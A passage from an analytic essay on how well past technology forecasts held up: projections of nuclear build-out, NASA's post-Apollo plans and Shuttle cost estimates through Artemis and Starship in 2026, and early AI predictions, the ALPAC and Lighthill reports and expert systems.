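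The IAEA's high projection requires builders to add 1,017 GW by 2060, or 29 GW a year. They added about 30 GW a year at the peak in the mid-1980s and have averaged about 6 GW recently. Even the low projection, which assumes that current trends continue, requires 15 GW a year. In both cases, the IAEA expects small modular reactors, of up to 300 MW each, to supply about a quarter of the new capacity. Their makers hope that factory production will lower costs, which rarely fell for large reactors. Too few small reactors are running or under construction to show whether costs will fall. The International Energy Agency, a separate body, expects 728 GW by 2050 under existing policies, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA*.

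### Which forecasts failed

Engineers of the 1950s were right in their main capability forecast, that fission could produce electricity reliably on a large scale. By 1993 reactors supplied 21% of American electricity, and the average American reactor has since run at about 90% of its maximum output. Some more ambitious capability forecasts failed. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The record of the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, is less clear. Larson expected breeders to take a major part of the market by 1992. Engineers in several countries built breeders that worked, but uranium stayed cheap, so few utilities had a reason to buy one.

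Forecasters underestimated what nuclear power would cost and overestimated how much would be built, and each problem made the other worse. American reactors cost about three times their estimates, and electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for. As orders fell, the industry lost the repetition that might have lowered costs. The French state kept ordering reactors despite these problems, and nuclear power came to supply most of France's electricity, using the same basic technology as the reactors that American utilities were cancelling.

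## Human space travel

American reactor builders had dozens of customers, but almost all the money for American human space travel came from the federal government, which was not yet funding it in the early 1950s. Wernher von Braun, a German rocket engineer who was developing missiles for the US Army, published the best-known plans of the time in the magazine *Collier's*. In 1952 he wrote there that a wheel-shaped space station about 75 metres across could be in orbit within 10 to 15 years for about $4 billion, and that 50 people could travel to the Moon within about 25 years. He also worked out a Mars expedition of ten ships and 70 people, which would have needed 950 cargo rocket flights to put the ships and their fuel into orbit, but in 1954 he wrote that people would need a century or more to get ready for it.

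In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. At the time, American astronauts had 15 minutes of experience in space. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline and eight years ahead of von Braun's magazine schedule.

NASA met the date partly by leaving out much of what von Braun had thought necessary. In 1962 it decided to send a small lander down to the Moon while the main craft stayed in lunar orbit, which allowed one large rocket, the Saturn V, to launch everything at once. NASA reached the Moon without building a space station or a fleet of cargo rockets, so it still had to find a reason and the money to build them afterwards.

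### The plan of 1969

President Nixon asked a committee under his vice president, Spiro Agnew, what should follow Apollo. The Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), which Nixon received two months after the first Moon landing, proposed a reusable shuttle, a station for 6 to 12 people and a nuclear-powered rocket stage for longer journeys. NASA could later join several stations into a base for 50 to 100 people. Under the most expensive of three options, NASA's spending would rise from $4 billion a year to $8–10 billion by 1980, and a crew would leave for Mars in the mid-1980s. The second option scheduled the Mars launch for 1986, and the third set no date for it.

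NASA had wanted to go faster, and in August 1969 it showed the committee a schedule in which a crew would leave for Mars on 12 November 1981 and arrive on 9 August 1982 (Logsdon, 2014, *Lessons from the Past*). The dates were exact because Earth and Mars are well placed for the journey only about once every two years. The committee thought a 1981 launch was technically achievable, but it rejected the fastest possible programme because the government would not pay for it.

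| | Date in the 1969 plans | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable shuttle | 1977 | First flight in 1981 |
| Permanent space station | 1977 | Permanent crew from 2000 |
| Base on the Moon | Late 1970s at the earliest | None |
| People on Mars | 1980s | None |

These were proposals, and Nixon never adopted them as a whole. Space travel therefore fits the definition of a reversal less well than reactor orders do, because the final payer had never committed to the parts that were not carried out. NASA had nevertheless spent public money on the Saturn V and its launch facilities, and Logsdon writes that it developed them expecting to use them often and for many years.

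### A budget that peaked before the landing

NASA's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, as the US government's historical budget tables show:

| Fiscal year | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA spending ($ billion) | 1.3 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of federal spending | 1.2% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

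NASA's inflation-adjusted spending fell 37% between fiscal 1966 and fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the Moon landing. By 1971 it was less than half of the 1966 amount, and by 1975 about a third. Because pensions and similar automatic payments grew quickly, Logsdon prefers to measure NASA's share of only the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year. That share fell from 19% in 1966 to about 6% in 1973.

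Part of the decline was normal, because designing and testing a rocket costs more than building further copies, and by 1966 NASA had already paid for most of its factories, test stands and launch pads. New projects could have offset it, but President Johnson approved none of NASA's proposals for the period after Apollo, while the Vietnam War and social programmes competed for the money. In 1968 James Webb, the head of NASA, ended production of the Saturn V after 15 rockets, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*. By the time the Space Task Group reported, the workforce, including contractors, had fallen from 420,000 to about 190,000.

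Nixon turned this drift into policy. In *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program* (1970), he wrote that Americans would "eventually" go to Mars, but he gave no date. He also wrote that space had to compete for money within "a rigorous system of national priorities". He had already told Thomas Paine, Webb's successor, that the public wanted cuts.

NASA had planned ten landing missions, Apollo 11 to Apollo 20. It cancelled the last in January 1970 because it needed the rocket to launch Skylab, a temporary space station, and cancelled two more that September after further budget cuts. In 1971 Nixon considered cancelling another two but let them fly. An explosion on the way to the Moon prevented Apollo 13 from landing, so six missions reached the surface. As the last crew left in December 1972, Nixon said that people might not walk on the Moon again that century, and none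 did.

### The Space Shuttle as a cost forecast

The Shuttle was the only part of the 1969 plan that Nixon approved. Nixon (1972), in *President Nixon's 1972 Announcement on the Space Shuttle*, promised that the Shuttle would make near space "easily accessible" in the 1980s and 1990s. An ordinary rocket is destroyed each time it flies, and engineers expected a reusable vehicle to cut costs enormously. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, quotes one of them, Clauser, who thought in 1969 that ordinary citizens would be able to afford a trip to the Moon within a decade. A year later, Max Hunter of the aircraft maker Lockheed proposed a cost of about $350,000 a flight at 95 flights a year.

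NASA hired a consultancy, Mathematica, to find out whether the Shuttle would pay for itself. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) compared the cost of flying a list of future missions on throwaway rockets and on a shuttle, then calculated how much development spending the savings would justify. Future savings were discounted at 10% a year. The first design, with two fully reusable stages, was expected to require $12.8 billion in development and other initial costs, so it needed about 500 flights between 1978 and 1990 to break even. About 850 flights over the same period would justify $20 billion.

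Their main case in May 1971 assumed 736 flights, or 57 a year. That seemed reasonable because the United States had averaged the equivalent of 61 a year from 1964 to 1969. Most of the expected saving was on satellites, not launches. Crews would bring satellites back to Earth to be repaired and improved, so that owners could fly them again instead of buying new ones. Astronauts did repair the Hubble telescope and a few other satellites, and returned a handful to Earth, but hardly any satellite owners worked this way.

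NASA then changed the design to fit its budget. In May 1971 the White House budget office proposed capping NASA's budget at $3.2 billion a year, which was enough to develop the winged orbiter but not a reusable booster, Heppenheimer writes. NASA chose a large fuel tank to be discarded on every flight and two solid-fuel boosters that ships would recover from the sea. This design cost less to develop but more per flight. Heiss and Morgenstern estimated the initial costs of such designs at $7.5 billion on average, and cut their main case to 514 flights between 1979 and 1990, or 43 a year.

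NASA's 1972 description, *Space Shuttle*, gave a development cost of $5.5 billion and a payload of 29,500 kilograms, and said the vehicle would be operational before 1980. NASA expected each flight to cost about $10.5 million in 1971 dollars. In 2010 dollars, that is about $57 million, or $1,900 per kilogram with a full load. NASA's traffic forecasts then crept up again, and it was using a model of 581 flights when the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed its estimates in 1973. *More, Better, Cheaper*, a chapter in a later NASA book, still assumed more than 50 flights a year and promised launches at one third to two thirds of the price of existing rockets.

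The Shuttle had flown 38 times by the end of 1990, about 7% of the flights in the reduced forecast. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, an average of 4.5 a year, and never more than nine times in one year. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in *Shuttle programme lifetime cost* (2011) that each flight cost about $1.2 billion in 2010 dollars during the operating years, or about $1.5 billion with development included. The $1.2 billion figure is 21 times the forecast, and works out at about $41,000 a kilogram for a full load of 29,500 kilograms, which the Shuttle never carried. NASA often gave a cost of about $450 million a flight, which was still eight times the forecast.

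A low flight rate raises the cost of each flight because most of the expense does not depend on how often anything flies. NASA had to pay the launch crews, engineers and mission controllers all year. If these fixed costs come to F a year, each flight adds a further cost v, and there are n flights a year, then the average cost of a flight is

F/n + v

With round numbers of $3 billion for F and $100 million for v, a flight costs $170 million at 43 flights a year and $767 million at 4.5 flights a year. In this example, the lower flight rate multiplies the cost per flight by 4.5. The rest of NASA's error must have come from fixed costs, and costs of work on each vehicle, that were far above the forecast.

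The Shuttle flew less often than planned, for both technical and commercial reasons. NASA had planned to prepare an orbiter for its next flight in about two weeks, but never did so in less than 54 days. Technicians had to inspect more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles by hand and overhaul the engines. In January 1986 the orbiter *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Shuttle did not fly again for 32 months, and the government moved commercial satellites to other rockets. Demand for launches had also fallen since the 1960s. Satellites had begun to last for years instead of months, so the United States needed only about 20 launches a year in the early 1980s.

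Several people had seen the danger. In 1969 the Space Task Group warned that flying rarely would waste skilled labour and that stretching out production would raise unit costs. In October 1971 Alexander Flax, who chaired a panel of presidential science advisers, wrote that most of its members doubted the Shuttle could succeed without a long-term national commitment like the one behind Apollo. Heiss and Morgenstern insisted that the government should build a shuttle only if it could show what the flights were for. But their lists of missions came from NASA and the Department of Defense. NASA wanted the Shuttle, and more flights on the list made the case for it stronger.

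### Why the money stopped

The simplest explanation is that Apollo achieved its political purpose, which for Kennedy was to beat the Soviet Union. The Space Task Group noted that the race was won for the time being, and that public frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped Apollo win approval in 1961, had disappeared. Nixon's aide Clay Whitehead said that neither NASA nor anyone else had given the White House a compelling reason to push on. Apollo's political success explains the lack of a successor better than it explains when the budget peaked, since the budget began to fall before the race was won. By then Congress had paid for most of what NASA needed to win.

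Fading public enthusiasm is a weaker explanation, because most Americans had never supported the spending. In 2003 the historian Roger Launius collected the opinion polls. In 1961, when Gallup asked whether the country should spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, 33% said yes and 58% said no. In the summer of 1965 about a third wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to increase it. By early 1969 the figures were 40% and 14%. Around the time of the landing, 53% thought that Apollo had been worth its cost, but in another Gallup poll that summer the same share opposed trying to land people on Mars. Support for cuts did grow, but only by a few points while the budget fell by a third. The presidents' response to public opinion changed more, since Nixon cited the polls as a reason to stop whereas Kennedy had gone ahead despite them.

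Reliance on a single buyer made the programme vulnerable to such a change. If one American electricity company cancelled a reactor, another might still want one, but the Saturn V had no other buyer. A single buyer can also keep a programme going, as the French state did with reactors and the Soviet government did with human spaceflight. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972, but the government turned to small space stations and kept sending crews to them until the country broke up in 1991.

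Technical difficulty might well have defeated the Mars plan, although it was not what ended the Moon landings. The Space Task Group expected flights of 500 to 600 days, and the longest single stay in space is still 437 days. The heaviest vehicle NASA has landed on Mars, the Perseverance rover, weighs about one tonne, while a lander for a crew would have to weigh tens of tonnes. Nobody funded the mission, so its 1981 date was never properly tested, but that date was probably too early even with funding.

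The best explanation for why the decline lasted is that nobody found a paying use for people in orbit. Von Braun had expected the crew of his station to watch the weather and foreign armies through telescopes. Arthur C. Clarke, the British writer who proposed communications satellites in 1945, imagined them as stations with crews. Automatic satellites soon did these jobs, and they didn't need food, air or a way home. Private passengers have paid for some flights since 2001, when an American businessman, Dennis Tito, spent a reported $20 million on a week in orbit, but there are too few of them to support an industry. Without enough paying customers, human space travel depended on governments that valued it for prestige or exploration, and most presidents after Nixon kept his rule that it must compete with all other government spending.

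### Satellites and probes

Uncrewed space technology did as well as its promoters had hoped, and sometimes better. The first commercial communications satellite over the Atlantic, launched in 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls. Four years later, satellites relayed the Moon landing live to much of the world. The Space Task Group listed worldwide navigation among the likely benefits of space. The American military completed the Global Positioning System in the mid-1990s, and billions of people now have a receiver in their phones.

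The planetary programme also came close to its plan. In 1970 Nixon promised a robotic landing on Mars and visits to all the outer planets. Two Viking craft landed on Mars in 1976. NASA replaced the planned "Grand Tour" of the outer planets with two cheaper Voyager craft, launched in 1977, and one of them had passed Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune by 1989. No craft reached Pluto until 2015. These projects used the same kinds of rocket as human space travel and shared its budget problems. But each probe was a single purchase that could succeed without a permanent base or dozens of later flights, and the communications satellites had paying customers.

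### Later attempts to leave Earth orbit

New dates for going to the Moon and Mars appeared every decade or two. NASA's 1983 anniversary material, which includes Seigel (1983) in *Space Flight*, contains a prediction of a Moon base and a Mars expedition by 2008. In July 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed completing a space station, returning to the Moon and going on to Mars, and he later set 2019 as the deadline for Mars. NASA's plan had an estimated cost of about $500 billion over several decades, and Congress refused to fund it. In 1990 an official review recommended a budget that would have reached almost $40 billion by 2000, in that year's prices. The actual budget in 2000 was $13.6 billion, according to Logsdon.

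In 2004 President George W. Bush set a target of 2020 for a return to the Moon, and NASA began the Constellation programme to build new rockets and a new capsule. A review in 2009 concluded that exploration beyond Earth orbit needed up to $3 billion a year more than the planned budget of $18.7 billion. President Obama cancelled Constellation the next year. Congress kept the capsule, Orion, and ordered a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). NASA was supposed to have the SLS ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

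Forecasts for a station in Earth orbit did better. President Reagan approved one in 1984, astronauts assembled the International Space Station from 1998, and crews have lived there continuously since November 2000. Experts in the 1996 book *Reality Check* had expected an operational station in 2004 and people on Mars in 2020, according to Skran (2026). Their station date was four years too late, because by 1996 governments had already committed the money and built some of the parts, though nobody had ordered a ship for Mars.

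### Launch prices, Starship and Artemis in late 2026

Launch prices have fallen a great deal since the Shuttle. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, first landed the booster of its Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 and flew a used one in 2017. Skran gives the 2026 price of a full Falcon 9 as about $3,250 a kilogram to low orbit and compares it with $100,000 from the 1996 book. The comparison exaggerates the fall, since launches on many commercial rockets in the 1990s cost between $5,000 and $20,000 a kilogram. The $3,250 figure is also based on the load Falcon 9 can lift when SpaceX does not recover the booster. With recovery, the rocket carries about a quarter less, so the same total price comes to about $4,200 a kilogram.

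In 1972, NASA forecast a Shuttle launch cost of $1,900 a kilogram in 2010 dollars, or about $2,900 in 2026 dollars. SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9 has come fairly close to that cost, about four decades late, though most of its flights carry no people. SpaceX has also reached the flight rate that NASA hoped for. It launched Falcon 9 more than 160 times in 2025, but it created much of the demand itself, because most of those launches carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service.

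Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, is meant to be fully reusable, like the Shuttle design that NASA gave up in 1971. In September 2019 Musk hoped to reach orbit within six months, but it took seven years. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) describes a shortened flight of nearly two orbits on 28 September 2026, after 13 suborbital tests. On 14 November the launch tower's arms caught a returning upper stage for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX lost the booster, which veered away from the launch site on its return.

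Skran expects fully reusable rockets to cut launch prices by another 90% within ten years. SpaceX has shown that it can recover a vehicle by catching it, but the Shuttle's orbiters also came back from almost every flight and were still expensive to fly. The cost of a flight depends on how much repair each vehicle needs and how many customers want to fly. SpaceX has not yet reflown an upper stage that has been in orbit, so the repair time and the cost of a routine flight are unknown.

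Artemis, the current American Moon programme, uses the Orion capsule and the SLS rocket, which NASA discards after each launch. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion to launch, excluding the lander. In April 2026 Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to travel that far since 1972. NASA had intended the next mission, Artemis III, to land on the Moon, but changed the plan in late February, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Artemis III will now test docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit in mid-2027.

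NASA has moved the first Artemis moon landing to Artemis IV, planned for 2028. In early 2019 it was also aiming for 2028, before the Trump administration brought the target forward to 2024. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will wait for tests before it chooses between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. China aims to land people by 2030. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, says he is less worried about the landers than about launching large rockets at least once a year, according to Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026). His concern is a reasonable lesson to draw from the Shuttle, though one launch a year is still a very low rate.

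The SpaceX lander is the larger technical risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026), the lander has to refuel in orbit from tanker flights, and SpaceX had not demonstrated transferring very cold fuel between ships by mid-November. SpaceX expects to do so early in 2027 and to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon late that year. A delay of a few months in either test would put the 2028 date in doubt. In October NASA's safety advisers questioned whether the landers would be ready and whether one uncrewed landing by each company was enough.

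### What the forecasters got wrong

The main capability forecast, a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, was correct. A narrower one, that NASA would learn to prepare a spacecraft for its next flight in two weeks, was wrong, and this error contributed to the worst cost forecast in the field. The deployment forecasts were even further off. As of late 2026, about ten people are usually in orbit, on the International Space Station and China's Tiangong, and nobody is on the Moon or Mars.

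The 1969 planners assumed that a country able to land people on the Moon would keep doing so and go further. Instead, the United States closed the production lines and the teams dispersed. It has now spent more than twenty years trying to land people on the Moon again, which took the Apollo program eight years.

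## Artificial intelligence before 2000

The founders of artificial intelligence set dates for a goal that nobody could define as precisely as a Moon landing. They set most of these dates within fifteen years of the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of their predictions to the original texts. He found that hopes peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.

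### What the founders predicted

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics considered beautiful. He also said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this last prediction, but his ten-year predictions suggest he meant a few decades at most.

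Simon's best-known sentence, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", dates from 1960, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. In the original, it is part of an argument about jobs. Simon expected employers to divide work between people and machines by comparative advantage, which means giving machines the tasks where their lead over people is largest. If a machine does accounts 100 times as fast as a person but digs ditches only twice as fast, a company with few machines will use them for the accounts and hire people to dig. Simon thought people would keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and jobs that depend on meeting customers face to face.

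Muehlhauser takes this context as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines are better at everything, so the economic argument does not weaken the technical claim. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2023, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another passage by Simon from 1960. Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". This was a forecast of what machines could do, for 1980 or soon after. The famous sentence, quoted alone, omits his milder forecast of how employers would use the machines.

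I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made the most specific forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would design better machines, and science would advance explosively, in 1978. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

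Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

A much more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about,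 and claimed that it could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so dates from 1981, so it is uncertain what he believed in 1970.

Other experts were more careful. J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran the Pentagon office that funded much of the early AI research, reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership until machines could do so, a period he said might last 10 years or 500. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need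 a different type of computer, in which many components jointly performed a function that none performed alone. Most early AI papers contained no forecast, and sceptics had less reason than optimists to publish one.

Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (figures are rounded). If the middle group's answers were spread evenly over its 30 years, the median date was about 2014. The first group's period ended in 1992 and the second's in 2022, and in neither year could a computer do most of the intellectual work of an adult. The largest group chose the longest period, but the survey came after several disappointments, and the same people might have given earlier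 dates in 1962.

### Why the early programs did not scale up

A typical AI program of the 1960s solved problems by searching. It started from the current situation, listed every possible step, then listed every step that could follow each of those, and so on until it found a path to the goal. The number of paths multiplies with every step, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion.

Chess shows how fast this happens. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking n moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about

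35^n

positions. That comes to 1.5 million positions for four moves, 1.8 billion for six and 2.3 trillion for eight. A computer that examines 1,000 positions a second needs 25 minutes to look four moves ahead, three weeks to look six ahead and 71 years to look eight ahead. A computer 1,000 times as fast can look not quite two moves further in the same time.

Programmers reduced the problem with heuristics, rules of thumb drawn from human experience for deciding which moves to ignore and judging how good a position is. Combined with much faster machines, heuristics were eventually enough for chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

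Everyday problems are worse, because they have no short list of legal moves and any fact might be relevant. Suppose a program must combine three facts to reach a conclusion. With 100 facts there are 161,700 sets of three to try, and with 10,000 facts there are about 167 billion. Multiplying the program's knowledge by 100 multiplies the search by about a million, so a program that worked impressively on a small problem could be useless on a realistic one.

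Many researchers therefore worked on "microworlds" with few objects and few possible actions. The most admired microworld program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. A user could type English instructions about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and the program moved the blocks, answered questions about them and asked for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous. Researchers hoped to extend its methods to ordinary conversation, but nobody managed it. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted his famous demonstration dialogue, and that the program was never reliable even within its microworld.

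The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble in 1965, in a report for the RAND Corporation called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He observed that work on games, translation and problem solving had each succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stalled. He argued that this happened because people do not think by searching through lists. A chess master sees at once which part of the board matters and only then starts to calculate. A listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means, usually without noticing the ambiguity. Dreyfus argued that programmers could not capture these abilities in explicit rules, because what is relevant depends on the context, and a rule for recognising the context would need further rules of its own.

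AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or misrepresented his argument, and some were delighted when an MIT chess program beat him in 1967. Muehlhauser, who expected to find Dreyfus's report weak, judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often overstated his case by writing that something was impossible for a digital computer, when his argument only showed that it was impossible for one programmed with explicit rules. Present-day systems run on digital computers but learn from examples.

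### Two reports and an amendment

The first large funding cut came in machine translation, a field related to AI that the American government paid for because it wanted to read Soviet science. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated carefully chosen Russian sentences into readable English. Ten years later, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency asked a committee of scientists to assess what the research they funded had achieved.

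The committee, ALPAC (1966), concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" without human editing, and that none was in immediate prospect. It cited an experiment in which people read Russian physics papers either in a human translation or in raw machine output. Those who read the machine output worked 21% more slowly and scored 29% lower on comprehension. One program translated the Russian name for guinea pigs literally, as "maritime piglets". The Georgetown team had editors correct its program's output, but this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

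ALPAC also found that the government had little need for machine translation. One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month (Hutchins 1996, *ALPAC*). The case against machine translation rested partly on cost, though a program that translated well would have changed the cost comparison. Hutchins, a historian of the field, thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor, but objects that it considered only the government's Russian documents. The committee also compared experimental programs on unprepared text with a 1954 demonstration built for a few selected sentences.

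The committee put total government spending at just under $20 million. Hutchins puts it nearer $12–13 million, because the committee's total included conferences, computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. He writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though some projects had stopped before it appeared and a few continued into the 1970s. The yearly figures are also erratic. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $600,000 in 1963, $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965, so its spending had already fallen by two thirds a year before the report. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects.

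Britain's equivalent covered the whole of AI. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to survey the field. He finished in July 1972 after two months' work, and the council published his survey with replies from specialists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). McCarthy writes in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey was meant to help the council decide on funding requests. Haigh goes further, writing in *Communications of the ACM* that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

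Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. He approved of automating particular tasks and of building computer models of the brain, although both had achieved less than their researchers had hoped. He criticized the general research between them, which he called "building robots", though it included programs for common-sense reasoning as well as actual machines. He blamed its failure on the combinatorial explosion. He argued that programs worked only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, so the intelligence in them was mostly human. The best chess programs played like a good English club player, and the general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the general research had a clear aim of its own, which was to find out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

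Lighthill's judgements have a mixed record. Some scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He sided with those who thought general learning systems with large stores of knowledge were an unrealistic expectation for the twentieth century, and they were right. But he also thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s American banks and the postal service were using it routinely.

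The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes. The next large British programme began only after 1982. In the United States, confidence had also collapsed in neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not compute certain functions. Funding for such networks soon fell to almost nothing, although most current AI systems descend from them.

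Most American AI money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It gave large sums to a few well-connected laboratories, chiefly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or promised results. During the Vietnam War, many members of Congress came to think that the military had too much influence over universities. In 1969 Congress first passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted defence research money to work with a direct military purpose. According to Communications of the ACM, Congress applied such a limit to ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, in 1973. The rule applied to every field of research, so the losses it caused in AI were not a response to missed forecasts.

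### Whether there was a first winter

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the first AI winter, which popular histories date from about 1974 to 1980, did not happen. He points to the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. It grew from about 600 in 1969 to 1,241 in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, almost tripling in what were supposedly the worst years. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, the field's supposed golden age.

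The growth of computing as a whole could explain some of this. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in the academic year 1970–71 and more than six times as many, 15,121, ten years later. SIGART's membership rose at a similar rate, so AI at least kept its share of the discipline. The Association itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

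None of these numbers measures funding. Society membership and enrollment in AI courses can rise even while laboratories lose money. The best testimony on funding comes from Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, quoted by Muehlhauser. Nilsson wrote that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. He called the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

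These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DARPA's new conditions most affected MIT, Stanford and a few other places, and people from those laboratories wrote many of the memoirs and gave many of the keynote speeches, so later retellings treated their lean years as the whole field's. American machine translation, simple neural networks and British AI probably each meet the definition of a reversal, though confirming this would require yearly budgets. For AI research as a whole, the membership figures and Nilsson's account are evidence against a fall of half in the 1970s.

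Expectations did fall, however. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, found the AI laboratory in "explosive growth", but remembered that a few years later the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Researchers lowered their hopes for general intelligence, but the field kept growing because they had found a more modest product to sell.

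### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that imitates an expert's decisions in one narrow subject by applying rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Knowledge engineers interview the expert, write the rules and test them on known cases. When the program makes a mistake, they trace the chain of rules that led to it and ask the expert what to change.

The rules are separate from the program that applies them, the inference engine. In one common design, the engine compares the facts of the case with the conditions of every rule, picks one that fits, carries it out and adds the result to the facts. It repeats this until no rule fits. Suppose a customer orders a computer with two disk drives. One rule adds a controller because disk drives need one, another adds a second cabinet because the controller does not fit in the first, and a third adds a cable to connect the cabinets.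 Because the engine contains nothing about computers, its makers could reuse it for another subject. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford did this with Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, by removing the medical rules and keeping the engine.

The best-known commercial system worked much like that example. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, also called XCON, to check orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and work out which parts each computer needed. It started with 480 rules. By 1986 it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million with R1 and a related system together. No outside audit seems to support the figure, but DEC kept paying for the system for years,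 which suggests that it was worth having.

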